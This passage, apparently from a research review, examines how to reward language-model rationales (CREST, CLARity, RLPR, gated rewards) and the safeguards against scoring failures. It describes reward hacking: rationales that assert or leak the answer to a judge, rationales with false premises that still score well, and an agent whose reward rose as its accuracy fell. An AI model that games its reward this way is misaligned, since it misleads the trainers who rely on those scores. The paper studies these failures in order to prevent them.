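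CLARity also rewrites some of the training data by turning options into separate statements and regrouping them into new questions. The table shows how much each part contributed for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over legal and medical questions.

| Training | Correct | Consistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Outcome reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Outcome reward, rewritten questions | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
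| Two stages only | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Full CLARity | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The reported 7.5-point gain is in answers that are both correct and consistent, while plain accuracy barely changed. The model was already 90.5% consistent before training, so CLARity mostly prevented the loss of consistency that the outcome reward would have caused.

This consistency had a drawback on the legal questions. Among wrong answers, the share with a consistent rationale rose from 58.4% under the outcome reward to 91.1% under CLARity. Readers can take a contradiction as a sign that the model's answer is uncertain, and CLARity removed most of these contradictions. The published counts imply that a consistent response was correct 65% of the time under the outcome reward (951 of 1,464) but only 58% under CLARity (1,150 of 1,990).

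People with professional qualifications in law or medicine rated 50 sampled responses from 1 to 5. Logical correctness and use of domain knowledge each averaged 3.5 for CLARity and 3.3 for the outcome reward. These gains are modest, and some of CLARity's printed examples still contain bad reasoning. In a legal example, the model argues that an agreement should be in writing, then rejects the option that states this, which the answer key also marks as wrong. In a medical example, it recommends ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for a gonorrhoea infection that has spread to a joint, then chooses cefixime plus azithromycin. This matches the key, but the key may be wrong, since ceftriaxone is the standard treatment and was one of the other options. The judge can miss these problems because it only checks which options the rationale endorses.

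### Giving the correct option half the score

A balanced score addresses evaluators that lean towards yes or no. It gives half the credit for accepting the correct option and half for rejecting the wrong ones:

balanced score = ½ · a + ½ · r / (F − 1)

Here a is 1 if the evaluator accepts the correct option and 0 otherwise, r is the number of wrong options it rejects, and F is the number of options. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the same kind of average for choosing judge models, because plain accuracy depends on how often each verdict is correct. With five options, four of the five correct verdicts are rejections.

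| Options that the evaluator accepts | z̃ / 5 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 1 | 1 |
| The correct one and one wrong one | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All of them | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only one wrong one | 0.6 | 0.375 |

Under the balanced score, an evaluator that rejects everything scores the same as one that accepts everything, and a rationale that consistently supports a wrong answer scores lower than either. The balanced score also fixes a problem Lee and colleagues noticed, that recognizing the correct option counts for no more than ruling out a wrong one.

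However, the change might make little difference to CREST's preference pairs. If the evaluator accepts the correct option, both scores rank rationales in the same order, by how many wrong options it rejects. Phi-2 seems to have almost always accepted the correct option, so its rationales would still be hard to rank. The balanced score would help more with an evaluator that tends to reject everything. It would also be noisier, because half of it depends on a single verdict.

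### Subtracting what the evaluator already knows

One can measure how much the rationale contributed by having the evaluator answer the same questions without it, then subtracting that score from the score with it. If the evaluator gets 4 out of 5 without the rationale and 5 with it, the rationale scores 1 point. If the evaluator gets only 2 without it and 5 with it, the rationale scores 3.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use this idea in reinforcement learning, but with the original question only. Their reward starts from the average probability that the model gives to each token of the known answer after writing its rationale. They then subtract the same average without the rationale:

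reward = p(answer with rationale) − p(answer without rationale)

The reward is the first probability minus the second, or 0 if the result is negative. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.2. Without the subtraction, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require theorems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

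The subtracted amount is the same for every rationale for a given question, so it cancels out in GRPO and in CREST's preference pairs, unless something like the limit at 0 changes the differences between scores. In CREST, the subtraction would matter mainly for the filter. It wouldn't stop rationales that just assert the answer, because telling the evaluator the answer can greatly improve the evaluator's score.

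### Removing the stated answer

Bare assertions and lists of verdicts would give no advantage if the evaluator never saw them. The simplest way to hide them is to cut the rationale off before it states the answer. Cheng and colleagues found this point on multiple-choice questions and grid puzzles by using a language model to identify the first part of each rationale that stated the complete correct answer. They checked 50 examples from each dataset by hand.

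Cutting everything after that point would also discard any argument that followed. Deleting only the statements of the answer preserves more but requires more care. In the planet question, deleting every mention of "Venus" would make a good explanation unreadable, so the method has to remove the statement that Venus is the answer and keep the facts about Venus. It also has to remove statements that the other options are wrong, since ruling out four options reveals the fifth as the answer. Even then, the rationale with false premises would still score well, because an evaluator could infer the answer from them.

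Another option is to penalize leakage instead of deleting it. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions for another model to solve. The rewriting model loses reward if its text makes the correct answer too much easier for a judge model to predict. This works for a rewritten question, which shouldn't contain the solution. But a good rationale should make the answer more predictable, so the same penalty could punish convincing arguments.

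### Using several evaluators and new kinds of question

Using several evaluators from different model families would make the score less dependent on one model's quirks. Averaging their scores would reduce the effect of a single poor evaluator. Taking the lowest score would be stricter, but could let one bad evaluator reject good rationales. Neither method would expose a misconception that all the evaluators share. Rationales that assert answers without supporting them would also still score well, because any competent evaluator can copy a stated answer.

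New kinds of follow-up question can catch some of what remains. The idea is to keep certain types out of training and use them only for testing. For the planet question, one could ask:

- Which of the five bodies is closest to the Sun? An evaluator that follows the rationale with false premises will answer Venus, which is wrong.
- Would Venus still have the hottest surface if it had no atmosphere? The good rationale helps here, while the bare assertion and the list of verdicts don't.

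These questions need their own answer keys, so they take more work to prepare than CREST's. The evaluator may also be able to answer them without the rationale, so the test should compare its scores with and without it.

CREST's test kept the option-by-option format used in training. CLARity's tests added two formats, one where the model judged each option independently and one where it answered questions built from regrouped options. The average share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose from 39.3% with the outcome reward to 52.0% with CLARity. But CLARity also trains on regrouped options, so only the independent judgements were a new format. The model wrote new reasoning for each question, so the tests didn't measure whether a fixed rationale could support further answers.

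### Multiplying by the outcome reward

Gating multiplies the rationale's reward by the outcome reward, so a rationale gets no reward if the final answer is wrong. With follow-up questions, the reward could be z · z̃ / F. A rationale that consistently supports a wrong answer would then get 0 instead of 3/5.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used gating to train reward models, which pick the better of two responses. In one example, a user asks for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the better response. But o3 pointed out that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini cited emoji and labels. A human expert had given four reasons, of which o3 matched three and o3-mini none.

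The training data included experts' written reasons for their choices, which a language model had split into separate points. The reward model lists its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matches them to the experts' reasons, using each one at most once. The reward is

reward = outcome × (sum of the precision at each match) / (number of human reasons)

The outcome is 1 if the verdict agrees with the human one and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the reasons listed so far that match a human reason. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, a correct verdict scores (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. The model therefore scores higher by putting its most relevant reasons first.

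Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way and 76.8% for one trained on outcomes alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 84.6% and 80.3%. The reasons changed too:

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
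| Reasons that praise one response without comparing the two | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the model's verdicts began to contradict its reasons. Their experiments therefore support using both signals, but don't show that multiplying the two works better than adding them, because none of the experiments tested a sum.

Other studies compared training with and without gating, which withholds the reasoning reward from wrong answers. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a judge that scored its reasoning. Accuracy was 45.7% when wrong answers earned nothing and 39.1% when the method simply added the reasoning and answer rewards, a difference of three problems on a 46-problem test. Stronger evidence is that 34.2% of wrong responses got high reasoning scores without gating. In *LongTraceRL* (2026),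 giving wrong answers the reasoning reward too lowered the average result from 59.0 to 57.1, even though the combined reward was higher by the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent's total reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

Gating gives no credit to good reasoning that ends in a mistake, though ACRE and RLTR both reward such reasoning on purpose. It also makes errors in the answer key more harmful, because a correct rationale that the key marks wrong gets nothing instead of 3 of 5 points. And it doesn't change the scores of the three rationales for Venus, since all of them reach the right answer. The reward models had to give specific reasons because the researchers compared those reasons with human ones, but follow-up questions provide no such comparison.

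CREST includes a form of gating, since its filter and follow-up pairs use only rationales with correct answers. Lee and colleagues didn't compare this with an ungated version, and the other safeguards have mostly been studied elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Tested with follow-up scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced score | An evaluator that leans towards yes or no | No |
| Subtracting the score without the rationale | An evaluator that already knows the answer | No, only with the original question in RLPR |
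| Removing the stated answer | Bare assertions and lists of verdicts | No, only in studies of transfer and sufficiency |
| Several evaluators | One evaluator's quirks | No, only in studies of transfer and simulatability |
| New kinds of question in testing | False premises, and writing that suits only the training questions | No, though CLARity tested new formats with new reasoning |
| Gating | Credit for rationales that reach wrong answers | Used in CREST, but not compared with an ungated version |
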